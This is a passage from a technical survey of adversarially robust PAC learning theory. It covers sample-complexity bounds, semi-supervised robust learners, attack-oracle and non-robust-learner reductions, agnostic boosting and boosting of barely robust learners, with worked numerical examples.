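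Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness doesn't increase the number of examples needed in the worst case over distributions. On a particular distribution, robust learning can still be harder than ordinary learning. With the conflicting pair, the adversary raises the best error from 0 to 1/2 and creates the coin problem described earlier. With the same constants as in the table, the bound for an excess error of 0.01 rises from 1,300 examples to about 67,600.

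Robust learning can also need more examples than ordinary learning for other reasons. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that for some pairs of normal distributions in $p$ dimensions, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, but robust learning needs at least on the order of $\sqrt p/\log p$. This is compatible with the new bound, which for halfspaces is proportional to $p$. Ordinary learning needs far fewer examples on these distributions than in the worst case, and an adversary can remove that advantage without increasing the number needed in the worst case.

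### Particular classes and perturbation sets

For some combinations of class and perturbation sets, learning can take far fewer examples than the bound, for example when the adversary can replace any input with any other. Montasser and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that a combinatorial dimension determines the optimal number for each combination. Hanneke and Shaeiri list this as an open problem.

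The form of the bound may extend beyond labels of 0 and 1. Gao and Qian (2026), in *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, study real-valued predictions without an adversary. Their learner has $M$ experts, and for each left-out example it has to pick one expert's prediction, using only the other labels. If the best expert has an average loss of $L$ and no loss exceeds 1, the best possible excess is of order

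$$\sqrt{\frac{L\log M}{n}} + \frac{\log M}{n}.$$

This has the same two terms, with $\log M$ in place of $d$. As in robust learning, the difficulty is rounding. If two experts predict 0 and 1 and seem equally good, their average is 1/2, but the learner must pick one of them. Gao and Qian coordinate these choices across all the left-out examples so that the rounding errors largely cancel. An extension to robust regression would need to handle infinite classes and perturbation sets, and the best bounds there still contain a dual dimension.

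### Inexact minimisers and trained networks

The theorem assumes that RERM finds an exact minimiser on every subset. This is a stronger requirement than in the reduction, where only the first call to RERM has to handle a sample that no classifier fits perfectly. In bagging, every call may have to, and finding a classifier with the fewest robust mistakes can be much harder than finding a perfect fit where one exists.

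The proof still works if each call returns a classifier whose robust error on its subset is within a small $s$ of the minimum. The bound on retained errors then rises by $s$ times the average size of a subset, from $r/2$ to $(r+sn)/2$, and the final guarantee on robust error gets worse by about $s$, or two percentage points when $s = 0.02$. But nobody knows $s$ for an adversarially trained network, because we can't tell from its robust error on the training data how much lower another network of the same architecture could go.

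Computing the exact score also requires a call for every subset. A random selection of subsets can be used instead, as in the realisable setting, but the approximation has to be finer. The error in the vote shares must stay below $\alpha$, whereas an error of 1/4 was harmless in the realisable setting. This takes on the order of $(d^* + \log(1/\delta))/\alpha^2$ calls. At $R^* = 0.2$ and 28,500 examples, the balanced $\alpha$ is about 0.05, ignoring constants, so $1/\alpha^2$ is roughly 440.

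Choosing the cut-off also requires a search. For each held-out example, the learner must find the highest or lowest value of $g$ over $U(x)$, which means attacking all the classifiers at once. A weak attack would underestimate the highest scores and overestimate the lowest, so the learner could choose a bad cut-off that appears good.

No experiment with neural networks seems to have tested the method yet, and the outcome is not obvious. Longer adversarial training can lower the robust loss on the training data while raising the robust error on new data, and Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that the vote might reduce this effect. However, each network would train on only half of the examples used for its score, and choosing the cut-off would use a third of the data. These reductions in training data change only constant factors in the theorem, but robust accuracy on images depends heavily on the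 amount of training data. A fair experiment would compare the vote with a single network trained on all the data with the same total computation, and would attack both equally hard.

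## What unlabelled data can and cannot recover

The agnostic learners described so far need a label for every example. Unlabelled inputs are usually much easier to collect. Gathering a million scans, for example, takes far less work than having radiologists read them. In the worst case, unlabelled data does not reduce the number of labels needed for ordinary learning, but it can for robust learning, because part of the robust loss does not depend on the label.

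A classifier is stable at $x$ if it gives every point of $U(x)$ the same label. A classifier that is unstable at $x$ has a robust loss of 1 there, whatever the true label is. Unlabelled inputs are therefore enough to estimate how often a given classifier is unstable. Labels are needed only to estimate how often it is stable but wrong.

### Running a realisable learner on every labelling

Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, use unlabelled data to turn any realisable learner into an agnostic one. Without an adversary, their reduction has three steps:

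1. Draw an unlabelled sample.
2. Run the realisable learner on this sample once for every labelling that members of $H$ can give it.
3. Draw a labelled sample and return the output of step 2 that makes the fewest mistakes on it.

Let $h^*$ be the best classifier in $H$. The labellings in step 2 include the one that $h^*$ gives. In the run on that labelling, the learner has a realisable problem in which $h^*$ is the truth, so its output probably agrees with $h^*$ on nearly all inputs and therefore has nearly the same error as $h^*$ on the true labels. We don't know which run this was, but step 3 finds an output that is about as good.

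With an adversary, $h^*$ may be unstable at some inputs in the sample. It then does not robustly fit the labels it assigns, and there may be no classifier that does, in which case the realisable learner's guarantee does not apply. For example, no classifier robustly fits the labels that a threshold at 0.45 assigns to the conflicting pair from earlier, 0.4 and 0.6 at radius 0.15.

Hopkins and colleagues therefore run the learner on every labelling of every subset of the unlabelled sample. One subset contains exactly the inputs at which $h^*$ is stable. For the conflicting pair and the threshold at 0.45, this subset contains only the point 0.6.

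The run on that subset is equivalent to a run in the realisable setting. Its inputs are independent draws from the distribution restricted to inputs where $h^*$ is stable, and $h^*$ robustly fits all of them with its own labels. The draws are independent because $h^*$ doesn't depend on the sample.

Let $\mu$ be the probability that $h^*$ is unstable, and let $q$ be its error rate on the inputs at which it is stable. Then

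$$R^* = \mu + (1-\mu)\,q.$$

Suppose the output of the good run robustly agrees with $h^*$ on all but a share $\varepsilon/(2(1-\mu))$ of the inputs at which $h^*$ is stable. Even if the output fails on every other input, its robust error is at most

$$\mu + (1-\mu)\left(q + \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\mu)}\right) = R^* + \frac\varepsilon2.$$

For example, let $R^* = 0.30$, $\mu = 0.20$ and $q = 0.125$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the output may disagree with $h^*$ on about 3% of the inputs where $h^*$ is stable, and its robust error is then at most 0.325. The remaining 0.025 of $\varepsilon$ allows for errors in choosing among the outputs.

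### The price of trying everything

Each unlabelled example is either left out, labelled 0 or labelled 1, so $n$ examples can require up to $3^n$ runs, or about 3.5 billion for $n = 20$. A small class needs fewer runs because its classifiers cannot produce every labelling. Thresholds, for example, need about 11.5 million runs for 20 different points.

The labelled sample has to be large enough to compare all the outputs, but its size grows only with the logarithm of their number. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the proof uses estimates of robust error that are accurate to within 0.0125. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 87,000 labels are enough to reach this precision for 3.5 billion classifiers at 99% confidence. Each further unlabelled example triples the number of runs and adds about 3,500 labels to this figure.

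If the realisable learner needs $n(\varepsilon, \delta)$ examples, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the reduction needs

$$m_U = O\left(\max_{0 \le \mu \le 1-\varepsilon} \frac{n\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\mu)}, \tfrac\delta3\big)}{1-\mu}\right) \quad\text{unlabelled and}\quad m_L = O\left(\frac{m_U + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \quad\text{labelled examples.}$$

The maximum appears because the learner doesn't know $\mu$. With the realisable bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri, $\mu$ cancels out. If $h^*$ is stable at only half of the inputs, half of the unlabelled examples are useful, but the allowed error rate on them doubles. The resulting bound is on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ unlabelled examples and $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^3$ labelled ones.

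The learner uses more labels than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate of supervised agnostic learners, by a factor of 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, because it has to try labellings of subsets of the sample. Without an adversary, it only has to try labellings of the full sample. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most $(en/d)^d$ of those, so the logarithm of the number of runs grows only like $d\log(n/d)$. With subsets, that logarithm grows in proportion to $n$.

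### When the inputs follow a known pattern

This reduction saves no labels for a class of finite VC dimension, but it also works when learning is possible only because of an assumption about the inputs.

Hopkins and colleagues give an example, due to Benedek and Itai, that has no adversary. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The class contains the constant classifier 1 and, for every finite set of points, the classifier that gives label 1 to exactly those points. In the realisable setting, one labelled example is enough, because a learner that predicts that example's label everywhere has zero error with probability 1. But uniform convergence fails. If the constant 1 is the truth, the classifier that gives label 1 only to the points in the sample fits every training example and is wrong on almost every new one. The VC dimension is infinite, so bounds in terms of $d$ are vacuous here,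 but the reduction still gives an agnostic learner.

The reduction based on boosting has difficulty with assumptions about the input distribution, because it changes that distribution when it reweights the sample. A learner that works only for uniform inputs may fail on the reweighted data. Hopkins and colleagues give a reduction that does not reweight. With an adversary, the realisable learner only has to work on the original distribution restricted to the inputs at which some member of $H$ is stable. Their reduction also uses the perturbation sets only to measure robust errors on the labelled sample, although the realisable learner may use them in other ways.

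### Two dimensions smaller than the VC dimension

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) ask in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* how few labels are enough when unlabelled inputs are plentiful. The answer involves two dimensions that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro introduced in 2019, and both depend on the perturbation sets.

The first, $VC_U$, is the largest $k$ for which there are inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $y_1, \dots, y_k$, some member of $H$ gives label $y_i$ to every point of $U(x_i)$ for every $i$.

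The second, $RS_U$, is the robust shattering dimension. It is the largest number of pairs of inputs that meet two conditions. The two inputs in each pair must have overlapping perturbation sets. Whichever input we pick from each pair, some member of $H$ must also robustly fit all the picks, where the first input of a pair has label 1 and the second has label 0. The two inputs of a pair may be identical, so $VC_U \le RS_U$. If we take one point from each overlap, $H$ shatters the resulting set, so $RS_U \le d$.

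The gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. Attias and colleagues use a construction with touching balls, which has a simple version on the line. Let the radius be 0.1, and divide part of the line into 1,000 blocks of length 1. In the block from $i$ to $i+1$, every classifier in $H$ labels points to the left of the midpoint $i + 0.5$ as 0 and points to the right as 1. The midpoint itself can have either label, independently of the other blocks.

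The perturbation sets of $i+0.4$ and $i+0.6$ are $[i+0.3, i+0.5]$ and $[i+0.5, i+0.7]$, which share only the midpoint. Of these two points, a classifier that labels the midpoint 0 is stable only at $i+0.4$, and one that labels it 1 is stable only at $i+0.6$. Since $H$ contains every combination of midpoint labels, $RS_U$ and $d$ are both 1,000. But $VC_U$ is 0 because any two members of $H$ differ only at midpoints, so no perturbation set can be entirely 0 under one and entirely 1 under another.

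Suppose that exactly one of $i+0.4$ and $i+0.6$ occurs in each block, and that $R^* = 0$. Then $i+0.4$ must have label 0 if it occurs, and $i+0.6$ must have label 1. The learner only has to find out which of the two occurs, and an unlabelled example shows this as well as a labelled one. In the worst case, a supervised learner needs on the order of $1{,}000/\varepsilon$ labelled examples for this class, whereas a learner with unlabelled data needs none.

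### Labelling the unlabelled data

If the learner knew exactly which inputs can occur, it could keep only the classifiers in $H$ that are stable at all of them. The remaining class has VC dimension at most $VC_U$ on those inputs. When $R^* = 0$, any optimal ordinary learner for this class needs on the order of $(VC_U + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ labels, and a proper learner can succeed.

With only a sample of unlabelled inputs, a classifier that is stable on the whole sample may still be unstable elsewhere. The 300-input class is again a counterexample for proper learners. All its inputs have label 1, so labels carry no information, and adding unlabelled examples is no better than adding labelled ones. Attias and colleagues therefore use an improper learner with four steps:

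1. Replace every classifier in $H$ by a partial version, which is undefined at the inputs where the classifier is unstable. An undefined value counts as a mistake.
2. Learn a classifier $h_1$ from the labelled sample, using a learner for partial classes and the ordinary loss.
3. Label the unlabelled inputs with $h_1$.
4. Run a supervised agnostic robust learner on these newly labelled inputs and return its output, $h_2$.

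The first step reduces the VC dimension from $d$ to $VC_U$, since shattering a set of inputs now requires every label to hold on a whole perturbation set. Only the second step uses true labels. It produces a classifier $h_1$ with low ordinary error, but the robust error may be high because $h_1$'s predictions can change under perturbation. The last step provides the robustness, and it can use as many inputs as necessary because $h_1$ labels them without more true labels.

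The last step needs an agnostic learner even when $R^* = 0$, because a few of the labels from $h_1$ are wrong and there may be no classifier that robustly fits all of them. If $h_1$ has ordinary error at most $\varepsilon/3$, then $h^*$ has robust error at most $\varepsilon/3$ against the new labels. The agnostic learner adds at most another $\varepsilon/3$. Going back to the true labels adds another $\varepsilon/3$, so $h_2$ has robust error at most $\varepsilon$.

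When $R^* = 0$, this takes on the order of

$$\frac{VC_U}{\varepsilon}\log^2\frac{VC_U}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

labels. The number of unlabelled examples depends on the learner in the last step. In 2022, the best available choice gave a bound proportional to $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner reduces this to the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, because its first-order bound grows only like $1/\varepsilon$ when the best robust error is at most $\varepsilon/3$. That is no more data in total than a supervised learner needs in the worst case over perturbation sets.

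The 2026 results also remove part of the original benefit of unlabelled data. Attias and colleagues point out that an ordinary learner in place of the first two steps already needs only about $d$ labels, whereas the supervised bound at the time was $d\,d^*$. Supervised learners now need only about $d$ labels too, so unlabelled data can save only the difference between $d$ and $VC_U$.

If only ordinary error matters and $R^* = 0$, the first two steps alone reach an ordinary error of $\varepsilon$ with about $VC_U/\varepsilon$ labels and no unlabelled data, even if $d$ is infinite. For example, suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and a linear classifier's boundary stays at least $\gamma$ away from all of them. Then $VC_U$ is about $1/\gamma^2$, or 100 for $\gamma = 0.1$, even with a million features and $d = 1{,}000{,}001$. For some other classes, only an improper learner can reach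 this error with so few labels.

### Three times the best robust error

When $R^*$ is positive, the same learner guarantees a robust error of only $3R^* + \varepsilon$. The best robust error enters the bound three times:

$$R_U(h_2) \;\le\; \underbrace{R^*}_{\text{mistakes of } h^*} + \underbrace{R^* + \tfrac\varepsilon3}_{\substack{\text{wrong labels}\\ \text{in training}}} + \underbrace{\tfrac\varepsilon3}_{\substack{\text{excess error}\\ \text{of } h_2}} + \underbrace{R^* + \tfrac\varepsilon3}_{\substack{\text{return to}\\ \text{true labels}}}.$$

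Suppose $R^* = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The partial version of $h^*$ makes a mistake exactly where $h^*$ makes a robust mistake, on 5% of the examples. The learner in the second step competes with this partial classifier, so $h_1$ may mislabel up to 6% of the inputs.

The last step measures every classifier's robust error against the labels from $h_1$. Against these labels, $h^*$ can fail on the 5% of inputs where it makes robust mistakes and on the 6% where $h_1$ is wrong, so its robust error is at most 11%. The agnostic learner comes within one percentage point of the best classifier, so $h_2$ has a robust error of at most 12% against the same labels. The labels from $h_1$ differ from the true labels on up to 6% of inputs, and $h_2$ may fail on all of those too. Its robust error against the true labels is therefore at most 18%, or $3 \times 0.05 + 0.03$.

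Ignoring $\varepsilon$, $h_2$ reaches the worst case of 15% only if it reproduces all of $h_1$'s wrong labels, which cover 5% of the examples, and also fails on another 10%. On a real dataset these mistakes might overlap substantially, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The guarantee is trivial once $R^*$ reaches 1/6, because one of the two constant classifiers always has a robust error of at most 1/2, and a few labels are enough to find one that is nearly that good. At $R^* = 0.05$ the guarantee is nontrivial, but a supervised agnostic learner with enough labels would get to $0.05 + \varepsilon$.

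The number of labels is now of order $VC_U/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, plus $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. Zou's 2026 result on partial classes removes those factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound gives an unlabelled sample size of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))(1/\varepsilon + R^*/\varepsilon^2)$.

### Reaching the best robust error takes more labels

Attias and colleagues also state that a learner needs at least on the order of $RS_U/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reach a robust error of $R^* + \varepsilon$, even if it is given the exact distribution of the inputs.

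The proof sketch uses $RS_U$ copies of the coin problem from the conflicting pair. This proves the bound for learners that have only labelled data, but not for a learner that knows the input distribution, because such a learner already knows which input of each pair is more common.

We can repair the argument for the class with 1,000 blocks by making the labels uncertain instead of the inputs. We add two outer inputs to each block, $i+0.3$, which always has label 0, and $i+0.7$, which always has label 1. Every member of $H$ is robustly correct on both. We make all four inputs in every block equally likely. The inner input $i+0.4$ usually has label 0, and $i+0.6$ usually has label 1. In each block, one inner input has the unusual label 20% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the learner isn't told which.

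A classifier that answers 0 at the midpoint fails on $i+0.6$ every time, and on $i+0.4$ only when its label is 1. If it answers 1, it fails on $i+0.4$ every time, and on $i+0.6$ only when its label is 0. The learner should therefore accept failing every time on the noisier of these two inner inputs. It can't avoid the choice by giving the whole block one label, because it would then fail on an outer input.

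Unlabelled data doesn't help here, because all four inputs are equally common in every block. The learner needs labels to find out which inner input is noisier. If the two noise rates differ by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, this takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels per block, or $1{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ in total. So the lower bound holds for this class when the input distribution is known, though the published sketch doesn't establish it for every class.

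### No factor below 3/2

Attias and colleagues show that a learner with only on the order of $VC_U/\varepsilon^2 + \log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ labels can't in general improve $3R^*$ to anything below $\frac32 R^*$, however much unlabelled data it has.

The blocks illustrate this too. Suppose all blocks are equally likely. The outer inputs make up 90% of the distribution, 45% on each side, and the inner inputs make up 10%, 5% on each side. The outer inputs have labels 0 and 1 as before, but the two inner inputs in each block now share a label, decided in advance by a coin toss.

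If that label is 1, the best classifier in $H$ predicts 1 at the midpoint, so it is robustly correct on $i+0.6$ and fails on $i+0.4$. If the label is 0, the best classifier predicts 0 at the midpoint and fails only on $i+0.6$. Either way, it fails on one of the two inner inputs in every block, so $R^* = 0.05$.

A learner that has seen no label for the inner inputs of a block can only guess the label of the midpoint. If it guesses right, it fails on one inner input, as the best classifier does, and if it guesses wrong, it fails on both. For example, if the label is 1 and the learner answers 0 at the midpoint, it gives all of $U(i+0.4)$ the wrong label and is unstable at $i+0.6$. Over many blocks, guessing gives an average robust error of 0.075, which is $\frac32 R^*$.

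The outer inputs matter here too. The published sketch uses only the inner inputs, which would let an improper learner give each whole block a single random label. The learner would be right on both inner inputs half the time and wrong on both otherwise, so its average error would be no higher than the best classifier's. When the outer inputs are included, this strategy fails on 45% of the distribution.

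Since $VC_U$ is 0 for this class, the permitted number of labels doesn't grow with the number of blocks. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 46,000 labels are permitted, ignoring constants. With a million blocks, at least 95% have no label, and the average robust error is at least 0.073. This lower bound approaches 0.075 as the number of blocks increases.

### Between 3/2 and 3

Ignoring $\varepsilon$, at $R^* = 0.05$ the known learner guarantees robust error of at most 0.15, and the lower bound is 0.075. Attias and colleagues left the best possible factor open, and no later work seems to have settled it.

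The closest follow-up, a 2025 paper on tolerance by Ashtiani and colleagues, gives a simpler semi-supervised learner. As before, the learner competes with the best classifier under slightly larger perturbation sets, and $R^*$ below is defined using those sets. Much like the learner of Hopkins and colleagues, it runs RERM on every labelling of the unlabelled sample and uses the labelled sample to choose among the outputs, but it runs RERM only on the full sample, not on subsets.

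When $R^* = 0$, the learner keeps only the outputs that robustly fit the labelling they came from. For $n$ unlabelled inputs, there are at most about $n^{VC_V}$ of these, where $VC_V$ is the analogue of $VC_U$ for the larger sets. The logarithm of that number is small, so a small labelled sample is enough to choose among them.

When $R^*$ is positive, this filter would remove every useful output, but without it there can be on the order of $n^d$ outputs. The learner therefore compares outputs in pairs. If two outputs agree on every unlabelled input where both are stable, it keeps only the one that is stable at more inputs. The number of labels it needs then depends on a dimension that can be larger than $VC_U$ but is never larger than $d$.

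This pruning may remove the best output, $h'$, and keep another, $h''$. Ashtiani and colleagues bound the extra error by the probability of inputs at which either one is unstable, which is at most $2R^*$. Adding the error rate of $h'$ gives $3R^*$ again.

That count appears to include some inputs twice. Where $h'$ is unstable, its robust loss is 1, so $h''$ can't do worse. Where both are stable, they give the same label and have the same loss. So $h''$ can make new mistakes only where it is unstable and $h'$ is stable. Since $h''$ is unstable no more often than $h'$, these inputs make up at most $R^*$ of the distribution, apart from sampling error. On this count, the factor for the tolerant learner would be 2. The argument doesn't carry over directly to learning without tolerance, because it relies on uniform convergence over a grid of perturbations, and uniform convergence can fail for general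 perturbation sets.

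## Learning through an attack oracle or a non-robust learner

RERM requires the perturbation sets of the training examples and a way to find a classifier in $H$ that makes the fewest robust mistakes on those examples. A developer may have neither, but may have a program that attacks classifiers or a training method that ignores adversaries. Learning theorists treat each such tool as an oracle, a procedure that the learner can call without knowing how it works. They then count the calls a learner makes as well as the examples it needs.

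### An attack oracle when U is unknown

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that doesn't know $U$ but can call an attack oracle on a classifier and a labelled example $(x, y)$. The oracle either confirms that the classifier is robustly correct on the example or returns a point of $U(x)$ that the classifier gets wrong. To defend against several kinds of attack at once, the learner can call a separate oracle for each.

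Their simplest method uses an online learner, which takes examples one at a time, predicts each label and then receives the correct label. The method goes through the sample and has the oracle attack the current classifier on each example. Whenever the oracle finds a perturbation $z$ that the classifier mislabels, the online learner receives $z$ with the example's label $y$ and updates the classifier. The method stops after a full pass without a successful attack.

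How soon this happens depends on the Littlestone dimension $\ell$ of $H$. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on every online learner, even though some member of $H$ labels all the examples correctly. If $H$ consists of 1,024 thresholds, the opponent can ask about a point in the middle and declare the learner's answer wrong, which leaves 512 thresholds that fit. The opponent can do this ten times, so $\ell = 10$. For the class of all thresholds on the line, $\ell$ is infinite, although $d = 1$. If the inputs are stored as 32-bit numbers, $\ell$ is about 32.

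If $R^* = 0$, some member of $H$ is right at every perturbation the oracle returns, so at most $\ell$ attacks succeed. The method then needs about $m\ell$ calls. The successful attacks determine the final classifier, and removing any other example from the sample wouldn't change it. By a compression argument, a sample of order $(\ell + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ is therefore enough.

The same paper shows how to make the number of examples depend only on $d$ and $d^*$, by imitating the 2019 learner with the cycling method in place of RERM. To inflate the sample without knowing $U$, the learner sends the oracle an artificial classifier that is right only at perturbations where the candidates' predictions form a pattern already seen. The oracle then has to return a perturbation with a new pattern, if there is one. The number of calls is exponential in $d$ and $d^*$ and proportional to $\ell$.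 Montasser points out that bagged RERMs reduce the exponential factor to a polynomial one.

Some dependence on $\ell$ is unavoidable. Suppose 1,024 points lie in a row, with the leftmost labelled 0 and the rightmost labelled 1. The adversary can move the leftmost point anywhere up to an unknown boundary, and the rightmost point anywhere beyond it. The learner already knows both examples, so more data doesn't help. It has to find the boundary through attacks, and Montasser and colleagues prove that this can take about five calls, which is half of $\log_2 1{,}024$. With infinitely many thresholds, no fixed number of calls is enough. An attack oracle is therefore weaker than RERM, which learns thresholds easily. The limit applies to agnostic learners too, because they must also handle cases like this one, where $R^* = 0$.

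### Twice the best robust error, or an exhaustive search

When $R^*$ is positive, the cycling method may never stop. On the conflicting pair, every classifier fails on one of the two points, so every pass includes a successful attack.

Montasser and colleagues give two agnostic learners. The less resource-intensive one is a version of the weighted majority algorithm. For a finite class, every classifier starts with weight 1, and the oracle attacks the weighted majority vote on each example in turn. If the oracle returns a perturbation $z$, the learner multiplies the weight of every classifier that is wrong at $z$ by some $\eta < 1$.

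Let $M$ be the number of examples on which the vote fails, and let $r$ be the number of robust mistakes that the best classifier makes. Each time the vote fails, at least half of the total weight belongs to classifiers that are wrong at $z$, so the total shrinks to at most $(1+\eta)/2$ of its previous value. The best classifier loses weight at most $r$ times. Its weight can't exceed the total, so

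$$\eta^{\,r} \le |H|\left(\frac{1+\eta}{2}\right)^M, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M \le \frac{r\ln(1/\eta) + \ln|H|}{\ln\big(2/(1+\eta)\big)}.$$

For $\eta$ close to 1, $\ln(1/\eta)$ is about twice $\ln(2/(1+\eta))$, so the bound on $M$ is roughly $2r$ plus a term that depends on the size of the class. With 1,000 classifiers, $\eta = 0.9$ and a best classifier that fails on 800 of 10,000 examples, the vote fails on at most about 1,780. The factor of 2 again comes from rounding, because the vote can be wrong when classifiers with only half of the weight are wrong.

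For an infinite class, the weights belong to simulated online learners. Each simulation runs the best online learner for $H$ but reverses its prediction in up to $\ell$ chosen rounds. For some choice of rounds, the simulation agrees with the best classifier at every perturbation the oracle returned. There are at most about $m^\ell$ choices, and the sample bound depends on $\ell$ through the logarithm of this number. The learner outputs one of its intermediate votes, picked at random. With a sample of order $(\ell\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ and order $m^2$ calls, the average robust error over this random choice is at most $2R^* + \varepsilon$. Once $R^*$ reaches 1/4, this bound is no better than the guarantee for a constant classifier.

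The slower learner reaches $R^* + \varepsilon$ by discarding the examples that no classifier can fit and boosting on the rest. RERM would find the largest fittable part of the sample in one call. With only an attack oracle, the learner runs the cycling method on every subset. It can abandon a subset after more than $\ell$ successful attacks, because then no member of $H$ fits it robustly, but 100 examples have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic learner wouldn't avoid this search, because it calls RERM on many subsets that no classifier fits. The sample bound again depends only on $d$ and $d^*$, and it grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms.

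Real attack programs also miss some perturbations. For an imperfect attacker that doesn't change over time, Montasser and colleagues guarantee low error only against that attacker, so a stronger one may still succeed. They also assume that some member of $H$ withstands all of this attacker's attacks. The learner updates its classifier after each successful attack and outputs the first classifier that survives enough attacks in a row. With $\ell = 10$, a target error of 5% and 99% confidence, 137 in a row is enough, and about 1,500 examples guarantee such a run. If even the best classifier fails on 30% of examples, a run that long will almost never happen. Montasser and colleagues left the agnostic version open.

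### An ordinary learner

In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020), the learner knows the perturbation sets of its training examples but has no RERM. It can call only a learner $A$, which can be any method that learns $H$ when there is no adversary. The classifiers that $A$ can return must form a class of finite VC dimension, and each input has at most $k$ perturbations.

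The method runs one boosting procedure inside another. The inner procedure takes a few training examples, replaces each with all its perturbations, and boosts $A$ until the vote classifies every perturbation correctly. If $R^* = 0$, this always succeeds, although the resulting vote may lie outside $H$. The outer procedure is the 2019 learner with these votes in place of RERM's classifiers.

The number of examples doesn't depend on $k$, but the number of calls to $A$ is of order $(\log m + \log k)^2 + \log(1/\delta)$. For CIFAR-10 images at the usual attack radius, $\log_2 k$ is about 12,600, so the learner would make about 160 million calls, ignoring constants. It also couldn't list that many perturbations, so it would need a way to sample them according to the boosting weights.

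Some dependence on $k$ is unavoidable here too. Montasser and colleagues construct an ordinary learner with error $\varepsilon$ that reveals as little as possible. Each call to it can leave a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the remaining wrong labels uncorrected, so correcting them all takes about $\log k/\log(2/\varepsilon)$ calls. For a million perturbations and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is four calls. If the robust learner can access $U$ only through an attack oracle, it may need as many as $k$ attacks. This is why the methods for unknown $U$ use an online learner instead of an ordinary one.

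The guarantee covers only $R^* = 0$, and the authors describe two obstacles to extending it. One is that the discard step, which still works in principle, takes time exponential in the VC dimension of $A$'s outputs. An ordinary learner doesn't minimise robust mistakes, so a single call doesn't identify which examples to discard.

The other obstacle arises if the learner keeps all the examples and uses agnostic boosting, which is designed for data that no classifier fits. Agnostic boosting controls the share of mistakes on the inflated sample, but a small share can still mean many robust mistakes. With 1,000 perturbations per example, a classifier that is wrong on one perturbation of every example misclassifies only 0.1% of the inflated sample, yet its robust error is 1. The paper finds that agnostic boosting in the style of Kalai and Kanade (2009) would need an ordinary learner whose error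 depends on $k^2$, so the number of examples would again depend on $k$.

### Agnostic boosting for ordinary error

Agnostic boosting without an adversary has improved since then. In *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025) measure a classifier by its correlation with the labels, which is 1 minus twice its error. Guessing has correlation 0. An agnostic weak learner must reach, on every distribution, a correlation of at least

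$$\gamma \cdot (\text{best correlation in } H) - \varepsilon_0 .$$

Suppose the best classifier has error 0.30, so its correlation is 0.40. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, the weak learner must reach a correlation of at least 0.15, which means an error of at most 0.425. The required correlation falls as the best classifier's error rises.

Like the reduction of Hopkins and colleagues, their algorithm relies on relabelling. It boosts on every possible labelling of the training set, including the one given by the best classifier. It then filters the resulting votes by the size of their majorities, which reduces their number from exponential to logarithmic, and uses validation data to select the final vote.

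If the best ordinary error is $E^*$ and the weak learner's classifiers have VC dimension $D$, the number of examples needed is of order

$$\frac{D}{(\gamma-\varepsilon_0)^2}\left(\frac{E^*}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac1\varepsilon\right),$$

up to logarithms. This has the same form as the first-order bound for robust learning, and any weak learner with $\gamma > \varepsilon_0$ will do. An earlier algorithm by Ghai and Singh (2024) needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples and an $\varepsilon_0$ that shrinks with $\varepsilon$. But it is computationally efficient, whereas the method of da Cunha and colleagues takes exponential time.

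Applying their theorem to an inflated sample wouldn't solve the problem of the one bad perturbation in a thousand, because the theorem bounds ordinary error. A version for the robust loss would have one clear advantage over realisable boosting. If the conflicting pair has equal weights, the best robust error is 1/2, so no weak robust learner can reach the required error of 1/3. The agnostic definition requires nothing better than guessing in this case, because the best correlation is 0.

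The relabelling step would need to change, however, because the best classifier may be unstable at some inputs. Hopkins and colleagues handle this by also trying every subset of the sample, which raises their bound on the number of labels to order $1/\varepsilon^3$.

### A learner that is robust on a tenth of the data

Ordinary boosting can increase robustness if each classifier is robustly correct on more than half of the weighted data. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) study boosting when a learner's classifiers are accurate but robust on only a small share $\beta$ of inputs, such as 10%.

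Their definition of a barely robust learner also requires that, on a share $\beta$ of inputs $x$, the classifier gives the same label to every input that shares a perturbation with $x$. If $U(x)$ is a ball of radius $r$, these inputs form the ball of radius $2r$ around $x$. The classifier's ordinary error must be very small too.

The boosting method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original distribution.
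2. Draw new examples, keep only those on which none of the classifiers so far is robust, and train the next classifier on these. Repeat this step for a total of about $\ln(2/\varepsilon)/\beta$ classifiers, or stop early if such examples have become rare.
3. To label a test input $z$, go through the classifiers in order. Use the first one that gives a single label to every input that an adversary could have turned into $z$.

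The larger ball matters in step 3. Suppose a classifier is constant on the ball of radius $2r$ around $x$, and the adversary moves $x$ to a point $z$ at most $r$ away. Every input that could have become $z$ lies within $r$ of $z$, and so within $2r$ of $x$. The classifier gives all these inputs the same label, so the method doesn't skip the classifier.

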